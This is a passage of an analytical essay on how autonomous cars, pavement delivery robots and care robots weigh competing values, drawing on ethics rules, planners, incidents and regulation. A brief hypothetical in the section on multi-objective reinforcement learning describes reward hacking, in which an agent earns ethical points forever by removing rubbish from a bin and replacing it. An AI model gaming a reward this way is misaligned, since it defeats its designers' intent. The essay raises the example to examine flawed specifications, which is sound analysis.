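The Munich researchers wanted their planner to follow European guidance on automated driving. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. A European Commission expert group added 20 recommendations in 2020, and in August 2022 the European Union adopted binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules constrain an objective in different ways.

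| Rule | Origin | How software could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction by age, gender or other personal features in unavoidable accidents | German commission, EU law | Prohibition: leave these attributes out |
| Human life before animals and property | German commission | Priority ordering |
| No offsetting of one victim against another | German commission | Prohibition, with an exception for generally reducing injuries |
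| People outside the car not subordinate to those inside | EU law | Limit on the weights |
| Less inequality between vulnerable and protected road users | EU expert group | Weight |

Leaving an attribute out is usually dangerous, but a ban on using gender or age requires it. The Munich planner goes further than the German rule, which applies to unavoidable accidents. The planner ignores age all the time, so it doesn't leave more room for a child on the kerb than for an adult. The German rule doesn't prevent a car from slowing down for the child.

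The ban on offsetting victims is harder to reconcile with a sum. Geisslinger answers that a planner works with probabilities, before anyone is certain to be a victim. He follows the reasoning that minimising casualties may be lawful if it reduces every road user's risk to the same extent, and he concludes that his planner complies. His results support the weaker claim that everybody gained, but by very different amounts. Compared with the standard planner, harm fell by 81 per cent for unprotected people and by 23 per cent in the automated car.

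He also bases the responsibility discount partly on the expert group's call for fair attribution of blame. That recommendation concerns who should answer for an automated car's behaviour, so it is weak support for giving a pedestrian less protection before a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Act sets no weights for different road users, and a fleet could be safer than human drivers on average while being more dangerous for cyclists. Ministers could rule this out when they write the principles. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to put the whole system into effect in the second half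 of 2027.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to compare a car's possible paths without assigning weights between rules of different rank. Each rule in a rulebook scores a path by how badly it breaks the rule. Designers rank some rules above others and may leave some pairs unranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, which used the method in its self-driving cars.

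Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist. Its top rule is to avoid hitting people. Two lower rules, one against crossing the centre line and one against holding up traffic, are not ranked against each other.

| Path | Collision risk score | Metres over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtake with plenty of room | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 20 |

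The rulebook rejects squeezing past because both other paths do better on the top rule. It doesn't rank overtaking against staying behind, which may reflect a real disagreement between traffic law and local custom. The designers can rule out the dangerous path without inventing a rate for trading one rule off against another.

The car still has to act, so the designers must rank the two lower rules, combine them or resolve the conflict another way. Censi and colleagues identify changes that preserve the decisions a rulebook has already made, such as adding a priority between unranked rules. A legislator could therefore fix the top priorities and let a city or a manufacturer fill in the rest. The city could decide whether overtaking ranks above the centre-line rule, but it couldn't allow squeezing past again.

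Leaving rules unranked shows where someone still has to decide which rule matters more, while a weighted sum hides this. If the rules are ranked, engineers still need to round the scores, as Halder and colleagues did.

### A weight that guarantees priority

A learning system usually needs a reward. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) show how a single reward can put an ethical goal first. Their method relies on calculation rather than the trial and error used to set many crash penalties.

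The designer writes an ethical reward, separate from the reward for the system's task, that subtracts points for breaking norms and adds points for praiseworthy acts. The method then finds the policies that would be best under some weighting of the two rewards. Among those with the highest ethical score, it selects the one that does the task best. Finally, it calculates how large the ethical weight must be for that policy to earn the highest combined reward, which is the task reward plus the weighted ethical reward. The learner receives only this combined reward, so it can use an ordinary learning method.

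Their main test world is the Public Civility Game, in which two agents cross a small grid and rubbish blocks the way of one of them. That agent can throw the rubbish aside, possibly at the other agent, or spend time carrying it to a bin. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Policy | Task score | Ethical score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it to the bin | 6 | 10 |
| Put it down out of the way | 9 | 4 |
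| Throw it at the other agent | 10 | 0 |

Putting the rubbish down gains 3 task points over using the bin but loses 6 ethical points, so the two policies tie when the ethical weight is 0.5. Throwing it gains 4 and loses 10, so it ties with using the bin at a weight of 0.4. Using the bin is therefore the best policy at any weight above 0.5.

Some of the same researchers later tried the approach with several learners at once, in a game where agents gather apples to survive and skilled gatherers can donate their surplus to the others. These worlds are tiny compared with a road, which is partly why the researchers could work out all the policies that matter.

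The guarantee also depends on the set of policies being finite. Suppose another policy scored 7 on the task and 9.99 on ethics. It gains 1 task point and loses 0.01 ethical points, so the weight would have to exceed 100. For the same task gain, the required weight grows without limit as the ethical loss shrinks towards zero. A finite model has a smallest ethical gap and therefore a sufficient weight, but a model of a car that can vary its speed and position continuously may not.

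The method also assumes that some policy fully satisfies the ethical goal. An agent can carry every piece of rubbish to the bin, but a car can't drive without risk. If the ethical goal were to minimise the risk of injury, a large enough weight on it would keep the car parked. Designers would have to define the goal as staying below a risk limit, which again means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

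Guaranteed priority also doesn't correct a flawed ethical reward. If an agent could earn points repeatedly by taking rubbish out of the bin and putting it back, a large weight on that reward would make it do so for ever. Still, the proof shows that in a finite model a single reward can protect an ethical goal from being traded away, provided the designer specified the values correctly.

### Learning from rare dangers

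Unlike an agent in a small grid, a learner on real roads rarely encounters the events that matter most. If one in 10,000 recorded moments is dangerous and the learner studies 250 random moments at a time, only about one batch in 40 will include a dangerous one. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, make their learner revisit high-risk moments more often. The learner chooses a target speed and position in the road, and conventional control software then drives the car to match.

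One learning method keeps the driving reward separate from an ethical cost, which combines collision probability with severity much as the Munich planner does. The learner tries to maximise the driving reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit that a person has to set. To do this, it subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. During training, the weight rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

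Li and Okhrin report that, in simulations built from recorded traffic, their system had lower ethical risk than comparison systems and drove no worse. But the task was considerably easier than real driving because the system received the actual future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random noise added, and didn't have to predict them. Pedestrians and cyclists are the people the system is supposed to protect, and their movements are often the hardest to predict.

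A limit on expected total cost has another weakness when harm is rare and severe. It lets a car take a high risk at one junction if the car drives very safely everywhere else, so it may not protect the person at that junction. The ordered learner of Abouelazm and colleagues puts safety before speed at every decision, but its tolerance would have to be very small for severe harm.

### Who should set the weights

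Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their customers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research by Jean-François Bonnefon and others, who found that people agree that cars should minimise overall risk but would rather ride in ones that protect their passengers whatever the risk to others. A buyer and a seller can therefore agree on a setting that endangers a cyclist. The EU ban on ranking the safety of people outside the car below that of its passengers is meant to prevent this.

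The Munich researchers want the weights to come from a consensus among all road users, but they also call user choice an important requirement. These aims conflict when a passenger's choice moves risk onto someone else. A passenger could reasonably choose a setting that protects others more than the law demands, but choosing one that protects them less, as with Tesla's faster driving profile, is harder to justify.

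Surveys of the public don't produce an agreed answer. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) collected nearly 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The preference for sparing younger people was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group of mostly Latin American ones. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, so even the responsibility discount would vary by country.

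Critics doubt that these answers are relevant to driving. Li and Okhrin argue that rare dilemmas distract from everyday decisions about following distances, busy junctions and giving way to pedestrians. The German rules forbid a car to act on preferences about age, no matter how many people hold them.

Geisslinger's survey avoided personal features and asked nine questions like the choice between options A and B. On average, the answers gave a weight of 0.53 to total risk, 0.35 to the worst-off term and 0.12 to equality. The 247 respondents were 80 per cent men and mostly German, and they found the survey largely through social media. Individual answers varied widely. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests that the next survey ask people which settings they could accept.

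According to a review by Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair, who replied to the Munich paper in 2023, argue in a later book that the public has to decide whom cars should save. But the public can hardly make this decision well by choosing abstract weights. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose showing people concrete conflicts while the software is being developed. For example, a car might pass cyclists at a legal distance that still frightens them. Developers would simulate this with different lighting and road surfaces, ask cyclists what bothers them, revise the software's priorities and repeat the process. Cyclists might mention noise or splashing water, which a model of collision risk leaves out.

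The Munich results would make a better survey question than the weights. Moving from the total-risk planner to the equal-risk planner reduced harm to unprotected people by 0.69 units and increased harm to people in the automated car by 5.42. A voter or regulator can judge whether that trade-off is worth making much more easily than whether an equality weight of 0.12 is right.

A regulator could also test a car's behaviour without seeing the company's code. Geisslinger found scenarios in which the different ethical terms led to paths more than 10 metres apart after two seconds, and he suggests using them as tests. If a car repeatedly takes the path the selfish planner would choose, its objective is selfish in practice, even if the manufacturer describes the weights differently.

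## Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots are small wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries along the pavement. They are much lighter and slower than cars, but they can put someone in danger just by standing still. An estimated 28,000 existed worldwide in 2025, according to *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026), and one company, Starship Technologies, operates in more than 80 cities.

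### A blocked ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy four-lane street in her power wheelchair. A Starship robot stood on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road on the far side. In an essay excerpted by the disability journalism organisation NCDJ, she writes that the robot didn't cross with the other pedestrians and didn't move as the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

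She complained on Twitter, and within two hours the university announced that it had paused the trial. Starship apologised, and its spokesman said the robots are meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that junction, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The company corrected the map there and began reviewing its other junctions. Testing had resumed by the end of the month, according to *After food-delivery robots were benched, Pitt tests putting them back*, a newspaper report reposted by Currier (2019). The service opened in January 2020.

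Starship's apology largely settles where the robot was, but we know only from Ackerman how long she spent in the road and how close the traffic came. Two other wheelchair users also complained. Heather Tomko told The Pitt News that she had been unable to get past a robot earlier the same day. According to The Spoon, Alisa Grishman said that one had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month.

If the mapping error is the whole explanation, the robot waited on the ramp because it followed a fixed rule about where to wait and the map marked the wrong place, not because it calculated a trade-off involving anybody's time. Starship doesn't publish the objective behind the rest of its robots' behaviour, but the standard planning method for such machines is well known.

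### What the planner adds up

A delivery robot usually plans in two stages. It first finds the cheapest route on a map of pavements and crossings. Then it predicts where nearby people will be and scores its possible movements, as a self-driving car's planner does. A simple version of the score is

cost = seconds + 0.2 × metres + closeness charge

with a hard constraint that the robot must never come within 30 cm of a person. Suppose the closeness charge is 2 for passing someone at half a metre and zero beyond a metre. Squeezing past a pedestrian takes 10 seconds over 12 metres and costs 10 + 2.4 + 2 = 14.4. Waiting for the pedestrian to go by first takes 13 seconds and costs 15.4, so the robot squeezes past. If the designer doubles the charge, squeezing past costs 16.4 and the robot waits.

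Distance is a flawed proxy for the pedestrian's comfort and safety. If the pedestrian steps into the gutter to avoid the robot, the penalty for closeness drops to zero and the robot gets through sooner, so its score improves on both counts. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) quotes a man who met a robot with bright headlights on a Chicago pavement: "we instinctively got out of its way." That encounter would count as a complete success under the formula above.

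### Robots that stop altogether

Designers can make a robot more considerate by having it keep further away from people, but if the distance is too large, the robot cannot get past them. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide must stay half a metre from anyone, so it needs a gap of 1.1 metres. On a pavement 2 metres wide, one pedestrian who takes up 50 cm at the edge leaves 1.5 metres, and the robot can pass. Two people walking side by side leave 1 metre, so it stops. It may stop even for one person if it cannot reliably predict where she will walk, because she might drift half a metre inwards and leave only 1 metre.

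Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours, although a person could walk through. Earlier researchers had tried to fix this by making the predictions less uncertain. Trautman and Krause argue that this won't solve the problem, because even a perfect forecast of each person's path may leave no gap if it ignores how people respond to one another. People get through crowds because others make room, and the robot in the example would have the 1.1 metres it needs if the two pedestrians moved 10 cm closer together.

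Their planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and assigns a low probability to combinations of paths in which any two of them come too close. They tested it on recordings of people entering and leaving a building, where it did about as well as the real pedestrians or better.

Commercial robots still get stuck. In Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks*, a transport consultant recalls two robots in Miami blocking each other until one backed out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes schoolchildren surrounding a robot, which stayed put until a passer-by shooed the children away. Haben Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, recounts meeting a robot while out with her guide dog. She waited for it to notice her and leave, and the dog sat down, but the robot didn't move.

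A planner designed on the assumption that people will make room freezes less often, but it depends on their being able to do so. Two people on foot can easily move 10 cm closer together, but a wheelchair user with a wall on one side and a kerb on the other may have nowhere to go. A model trained mostly on data from people on foot could easily overestimate how much she will give way. In New York Review of Architecture's *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems*, a company representative said of pedestrians, "If they yield to us, we'll go. Otherwise, we'll sit there forever." He also said that the robot would move out of the way of a wheelchair user who needed the full width, and that a human operator would take over if it couldn't. This is a sensible backup if the operator responds before the traffic lights change.

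### A sudden stop in West Hollywood

People can run into a stationary robot, but planners commonly treat stopping as the safe choice when no other option is safe, because the robot then can't run into anybody.

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood, California, when it collided with a Serve Robotics robot. He had been filming. Harter (2025), in *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy*, reports that the robot kept swerving into his path and then braked suddenly. According to Serve, quoted in Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way."

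Both sides accept that the robot stopped in front of the scooter. Their accounts of the moments before differ but are compatible. A robot that tries to give way and guesses wrongly will swerve to the same side as the person it is avoiding, as people do in corridors, and to the person on the scooter, this looks like obstruction. Serve blamed an error in predicting what Chaney would do and promised to set up an accessibility council, according to *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter* on the news aggregator Particle.news. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Serve's robots had worked in West Hollywood since 2019 and were still delivering there in 2026, according to Serve Robotics (2026).

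If a city judged robots by collisions alone, it would count one in West Hollywood and none in Pittsburgh, although Ackerman was the one left in front of moving traffic. Guidelines for judging how robots move among people therefore look at more than collisions. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, name eight principles:

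- safety
- comfort
- legibility, so that people can tell what the robot will do next
- politeness
- social competence, such as keeping to local customs
- understanding what others are trying to do
- proactivity, such as acting to end a deadlock
- behaviour that suits the context

They discuss measurements such as how near the robot comes to people, how abruptly it moves and how long it is stalled, and recommend asking the people who encountered it.

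Some of those measurements would have missed the problem in Pittsburgh. A robot stopped on a kerb ramp hits nobody and doesn't jerk, and robots and pedestrians normally stand still at crossings. To detect the problem, an evaluator would have to measure the delay and danger to the person the robot is blocking. The principle about context covers this, but only if the test's designer knows what a kerb ramp is for.

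### Four seconds against thirty

Suppose a robot gets across the road 4 seconds sooner if it waits on the ramp instead of behind it, but delays a wheelchair user by 30 seconds. Let *w* be the weight on one second of her time, with one second of the robot's time weighted at 1. Waiting on the ramp then adds a net weighted delay of 30*w* − 4 seconds.

| Weight on her time | Net cost of waiting on the ramp | Where the robot waits |
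|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | on the ramp |
| 0.1 | −1 | on the ramp |
| 0.133 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | 26 | behind it |

If only the robot's time counts, it waits on the ramp. If each second of her time counts for more than about 0.13 of a second of the robot's, it waits behind. A designer can therefore get this right by giving her time almost any weight in the formula.

The calculation assumes that the wheelchair user is there. If the company picks the waiting place in advance and puts it on a map, it has to average over all the robot's trips. Suppose a wheelchair user needs the ramp on one trip in 100. Over 100 trips, waiting on the ramp saves the robot 400 seconds and delays her by 30, so the company would choose the ramp even if it gave her time and the robot's equal weight. To change the result, it would have to count each second of her time as more than 13 of the robot's. People who rarely appear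 in the data can be disadvantaged this way even if nobody has treated their time as less valuable.

A robot that detects her approaching could wait on the ramp and move off when she needs it. But moving off might make it miss the crossing signal, delaying it by perhaps 40 seconds. If its delay and hers were weighted equally, the robot would stay on the ramp, because its 40-second delay would be longer than her 30-second one, and she would spend those 30 seconds in the road.

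Her seconds in the road are worse than seconds spent waiting on a pavement, but the formula counts them equally. Someone defending the single objective will say that the designer should add the risk of injury as another attribute. Suppose 30 seconds in the road carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury. At the weight used for the driverless taxi, 10,000 minutes per injury, that risk adds one minute to the total for staying. Staying now counts as 90 seconds and moving as 40, so the robot moves.

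The extra attribute works in this case, but it fails if moving off would delay the robot by two minutes. Because 120 is more than 90, the robot would leave her in the traffic to avoid delivering somebody's lunch late. The designer could raise the weight again, but a hard constraint against stopping on ramps is simpler. The ramp is her only safe way out of the road, and keeping it clear nearly always causes little delay. With the constraint, the robot doesn't need to estimate her risk or the value of her time, or to recognise a wheelchair.

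The constraint has to apply before the robot reaches the ramp. In a tweet that Food On Demand reproduces, Ackerman pointed out that a robot waiting for a safe moment to cross keeps the person in the road once the light changes. By then the robot may be unable to avoid both rolling into traffic and staying where it is, since there may be pedestrians behind it. The better rule is to enter the ramp only when the way across is clear, much as drivers in Britain may not enter a yellow box junction unless their exit is clear.

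Starship said it already had such a rule, but its robot blocked the ramp because the map was wrong. A larger weight on Ackerman's safety would not have corrected the map. A robot that checked for ramps with its own cameras might have caught the error.

Ackerman herself doubted that the robots had anywhere suitable to wait. At a narrow corner, a robot that keeps off the ramp may block the pavement behind it, which is roughly what Tomko encountered. It may be best to have no robot at such a corner, but the planner can't choose that option because it only compares movements for a robot already out on a delivery.

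### Permits, petitions and bans

Whether robots should be on pavements at all is a question for companies and lawmakers. More than 20 American states class delivery robots as pedestrians, according to McClure. Pennsylvania's 2020 law also does this, and requires the robots to give way to people on foot. In October 2026 police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, after she allegedly refused to let a robot past, and cited her for disorderly conduct. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* quotes her as saying, "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did." Marvin isn't a typical pedestrian, because she blocks robots on purpose, usually for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. But a robot's duty to yield is less useful to the public if the police can be called when someone insists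 on it.

Miami-Dade County in Florida drafted rules that read much like a list of hard constraints. Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026) lists them:

- a speed limit of 8 mph on pavements, or 6 mph where there are many pedestrians
- priority for pedestrians at all times
- no blocking of wheelchair ramps or crossings
- no standing on the pavement for more than 30 minutes, except during a delivery or in approved areas
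- a report to the county within 24 hours of any injury or damage

The ban on blocking ramps would have covered Ackerman's case, but the 30-minute limit would not have helped her. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) gives 17 November as the expected date of the final vote.

The county then estimated that enforcing the plan would require three new employees, at a total cost of $251,773 a year. With a maximum fine of $500, it would have to collect more than 500 fines a year to cover this if permits raised nothing. County code bars a scheme that costs more than its fees bring in, as Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reports. There may be good reasons for this rule, but it compares only fees with costs, so it gives no weight to any injuries that enforcement might prevent.

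Chicago has gone further in asking what the robots are for. The city licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and Serve started there in September 2025, under a pilot that ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. According to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, the city's transport department wants to know whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users." Any robot would soon break that condition if it were a hard constraint. Treating it as a trade-off would require a weight for inconvenience, which the city hasn't stated. Some inconvenience could be worth accepting, because fewer car trips would benefit pedestrians too.

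By October 2026, more than 4,600 people had signed a petition to suspend the pilot, up from about 800 a year before, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. The petition form has an optional field for incidents, and MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* quotes the organiser on reports of collisions, injuries and blocked emergency vehicles. Nobody seems to have checked these allegations independently. A much better documented incident occurred at the end of August 2026, when a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots crowding a Chicago pavement. The company told ABC7 Los Angeles that an error had made several of them reroute at once (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). No single robot was the obstruction, so each might have planned its own route sensibly.

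Other places have come to different conclusions. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021, and San Francisco limits them to less busy areas. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that Glendale, California, considered a temporary ban, then approved a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, although the mayor voted against it. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and the official in charge told Next City that complaints are infrequent.

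Santa Monica's experience should be weighed against the viral videos. But none of these figures comes with the number of trips or miles needed to calculate a complaint rate. Complaints also depend on people knowing where to send them, and Glendale's councillors at first didn't know which company's robots were on their streets. In a council paper, the City of Los Angeles (2025) says it hadn't reassessed the results of its pilot since adopting it, and asks for a review that would cover pedestrians and disabled access.

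### Who decides what counts

Those who blame the Pittsburgh incident on a missing attribute or a faulty map are largely right about how to fix it. Starship changed the map within days. Companies can make their robots account for ramps, bus stops and slow walkers, and each addition makes the next encounter a little better. Engineers would fairly add that no list of such factors is complete at launch and that users of every new vehicle learn from early mistakes.

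In Pittsburgh, however, the people who made those discoveries were wheelchair users who hadn't ordered anything. Tomko noted that she couldn't have used the service even if she had wanted to, because the robots are several feet below her reach. In Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, a Serve executive defended robot delivery as "an option for the consumer" and "not a mandate." Customers do have that choice, but pedestrians can't opt out of meeting the robots unless they stay at home.

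Ackerman's essay, quoted by Kalbag in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, argues that accessible design shouldn't depend on an able-bodied team foreseeing problems "that they've never had." The argument is partly practical, since a wheelchair user who looked at the proposed waiting points could have spotted the one on the ramp in a minute, while an engineer who knows only that the robot needs a flat place near the crossing might miss it. Ackerman later researched the subject and co-authored *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021).

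Consultation alone is a fairly weak safeguard. Starship said it had tested its robots with three British disability organisations before the Pittsburgh incident. A community group in Pittsburgh had also hosted a meeting that August where residents could question the company, but after the robots' withdrawal nobody had yet approached the group for further advice, according to TribLive. The university's pause was more effective because the university could stop the trial. Consulting people also doesn't take much effort. For *Robots Among Us*, a study in San José, students interviewed 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organisations by video call, for about half an hour each.

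Public participation can also misrepresent the people affected. In Chicago's 1st Ward, nearly 83 per cent of about 500 survey respondents strongly opposed letting the robots expand, and the alderman refused the expansion. People who fill in a survey about robots are more likely to be annoyed by them, and customers who find it hard to leave home may not have heard of it. A vote also counts each person equally, so a majority in favour of the robots could override the needs of wheelchair users such as Ackerman, who needed the ramp. An average over the robot's trips neglects them in the same way.

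I think residents have a good claim to decide whether robots may use their pavements, how many there should be, and how much delay to accept in exchange for fewer cars. Wheelchair users should help decide what the robots must measure, since they know things the designers don't. But their access to ramps shouldn't depend on either decision, and a city can require it from the first day of a trial.

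## Care robots that remind, wait or call for help

A robot that brings medicine mainly affects the person it serves, while a delivery robot's mistakes mostly affect strangers. If a patient refuses a dose, the robot can accept the refusal, remind them again or tell a nurse. Accepting the refusal may harm the patient's health, but reminding them or telling a nurse intrudes on a decision that is normally theirs. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have worked on this problem since the mid-2000s.

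### From a single total to several duties

The Andersons began with a single-objective program called Jeremy, which follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and is described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The user enters how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

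Suppose a patient turns down a treatment. Asking again would probably annoy her a little (−1 × 0.8) but might greatly improve her life (2 × 0.5). The total is 0.2, compared with 0 for leaving her alone, so the program recommends asking again. It would make the same recommendation whether she refused because of a false rumour or after a year of careful thought.

The Andersons abandoned this approach because most ethicists think it can permit violating one person's rights for a greater total good. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, but the Andersons wanted software to learn a rule for resolving them from cases on which ethicists agree.

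### Three refused doses

Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, describe software that builds such a rule in a dialogue with an ethicist. In one example, a robot has reminded a patient to take a medicine, the patient has refused, and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The table shows the scores for notifying, and the scores for not notifying are the same with the signs reversed.

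| What the medicine does | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | +1 | 0 | −1 | notify |
| Makes the patient a little more comfortable | 0 | +1 | −1 | accept the refusal |
| Ends debilitating symptoms | 0 | +2 | −1 | notify |

In the first case, notifying scores 2 points higher than not notifying on avoiding harm (1 versus −1) but 2 points lower on autonomy. The ethicist judged that preventing the harm mattered more.

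The software starts with a rule that treats all actions as equally good. For each case, it creates a reversed copy in which the wrong action ranks higher. It then tightens the rule until it fits all the real cases and none of the reversed ones.

The software uses contradictions to detect that something is missing. In the second case, the ethicist preferred not to notify, although notifying scored better on benefit, the only duty at that point. The software prompted for another relevant feature, and the ethicist added autonomy. The third case at first had the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict, so the ethicist widened the benefit scale to run from −2 to 2. In a fourth case, the medicine again offered only a small benefit, but the patient didn't respond at all. The ethicist wanted the overseer to know, and added a duty to maintain interaction.

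After the first three cases, the rule is that the robot notifies someone of a refusal if notifying scores at least 1 higher than accepting on avoiding harm, or at least 3 higher on benefit. Otherwise it accepts the refusal, so autonomy takes priority only when the stakes are low.

### How waiting changes the scores

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the Andersons programmed a similar rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk and email the overseer. The overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the greatest benefit of the dose and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot recalculated the scores as time passed.

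Suppose the stakes rise steadily and peak eight hours after the missed dose. The table shows how much better notifying does on harm for the first medicine and on benefit for the other two.

| Medicine | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | When the robot notifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | after 4 hours |
| Ends debilitating symptoms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | after 6 hours |
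| Adds a little comfort | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | never |

The pattern is sensible, but no ethicist chose the four-hour wait. The cases included leads of 0 and 2 on harm but none in between, so any threshold above 0 and up to 2 would fit them equally well. Within that range, the robot could notify almost immediately or wait the full eight hours. The software set the threshold at 1 because it raises thresholds in whole steps.

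Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a day in the life of a more capable robot called ETHEL. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this because the medicine only makes him more comfortable. Later, when he will soon be in severe pain without it, the robot reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem and fetches a nurse.

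*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) presents a design for a care robot with six possible actions and seven duties. The duties include honouring commitments, staying ready for work and not standing still for too long (Anderson and Anderson, *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*). The robot uses a learned rule to compare its actions in pairs, ranks them and takes the best. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports a version that ran in simulation and on a real robot.

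Sorting actions only works if the comparisons between them are transitive, and those made by a rule learned from few cases may not be. Suppose three actions score 1, 0 and −1 on avoiding harm and are otherwise identical. The rule learned from three cases treats the first and second as equally good, and also the second and third, yet it ranks the first above the third. A robot that sorted the actions with this rule might pick the second, although the first is better. The problem can't arise in the original choice between notifying and accepting. Learning from more cases could fix it, but someone would have to think of those cases first.

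### Would a weighted sum do the same?

A weighted sum would work just as well for the three refused doses. With weights of 2 for avoiding harm, 1.5 for autonomy and 1 for benefit, notifying leads by 1 in the first case, trails by 1 in the second and leads by 1 in the third.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen argue that fixed weights can't capture how duties relate to one another, and two of their hospital cases support this. In both, a patient refuses treatment and the doctor must decide whether to try again to persuade him. One patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The other refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Here, respecting a refusal scores 2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning informed and free of pressure, and 1 if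 it isn't.

| Refusal | Lead for trying again on harm | On benefit | On autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 4 | 4 | −3 | accept |
| Chemotherapy | 2 | 2 | −2 | try again |

No choice of weights gets both the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case right. To get the chemotherapy case right, one unit of harm and one of benefit must together outweigh one unit of autonomy. But then four units of harm and four of benefit must outweigh three units of autonomy, which is the wrong result in the antibiotic case.

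A defender of single objectives can answer by changing the scores. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 on autonomy instead of 2, the weighted sum, with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, matches the learned hospital rule in all 18 possible cases. But this works only because the harm scale stops at 2. If someone later added a more serious level of harm, the sum could override a fully autonomous refusal again.

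The learned hospital rule protects such refusals, because under it the doctor should try again only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a severe loss of benefit. The reminder robot lost this protection. Its autonomy scale has no separate level for a fully autonomous refusal, and under the rule in Scientific American it challenges any refusal that would lead to harm, even though the designers assume the patient is a competent adult. If the religious patient had this robot, it would email his doctor. That is much milder than forcing him to take the pill, and the doctor may well respect his decision, but the patient might have preferred to keep it private.

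### A robot rewarded for doses taken

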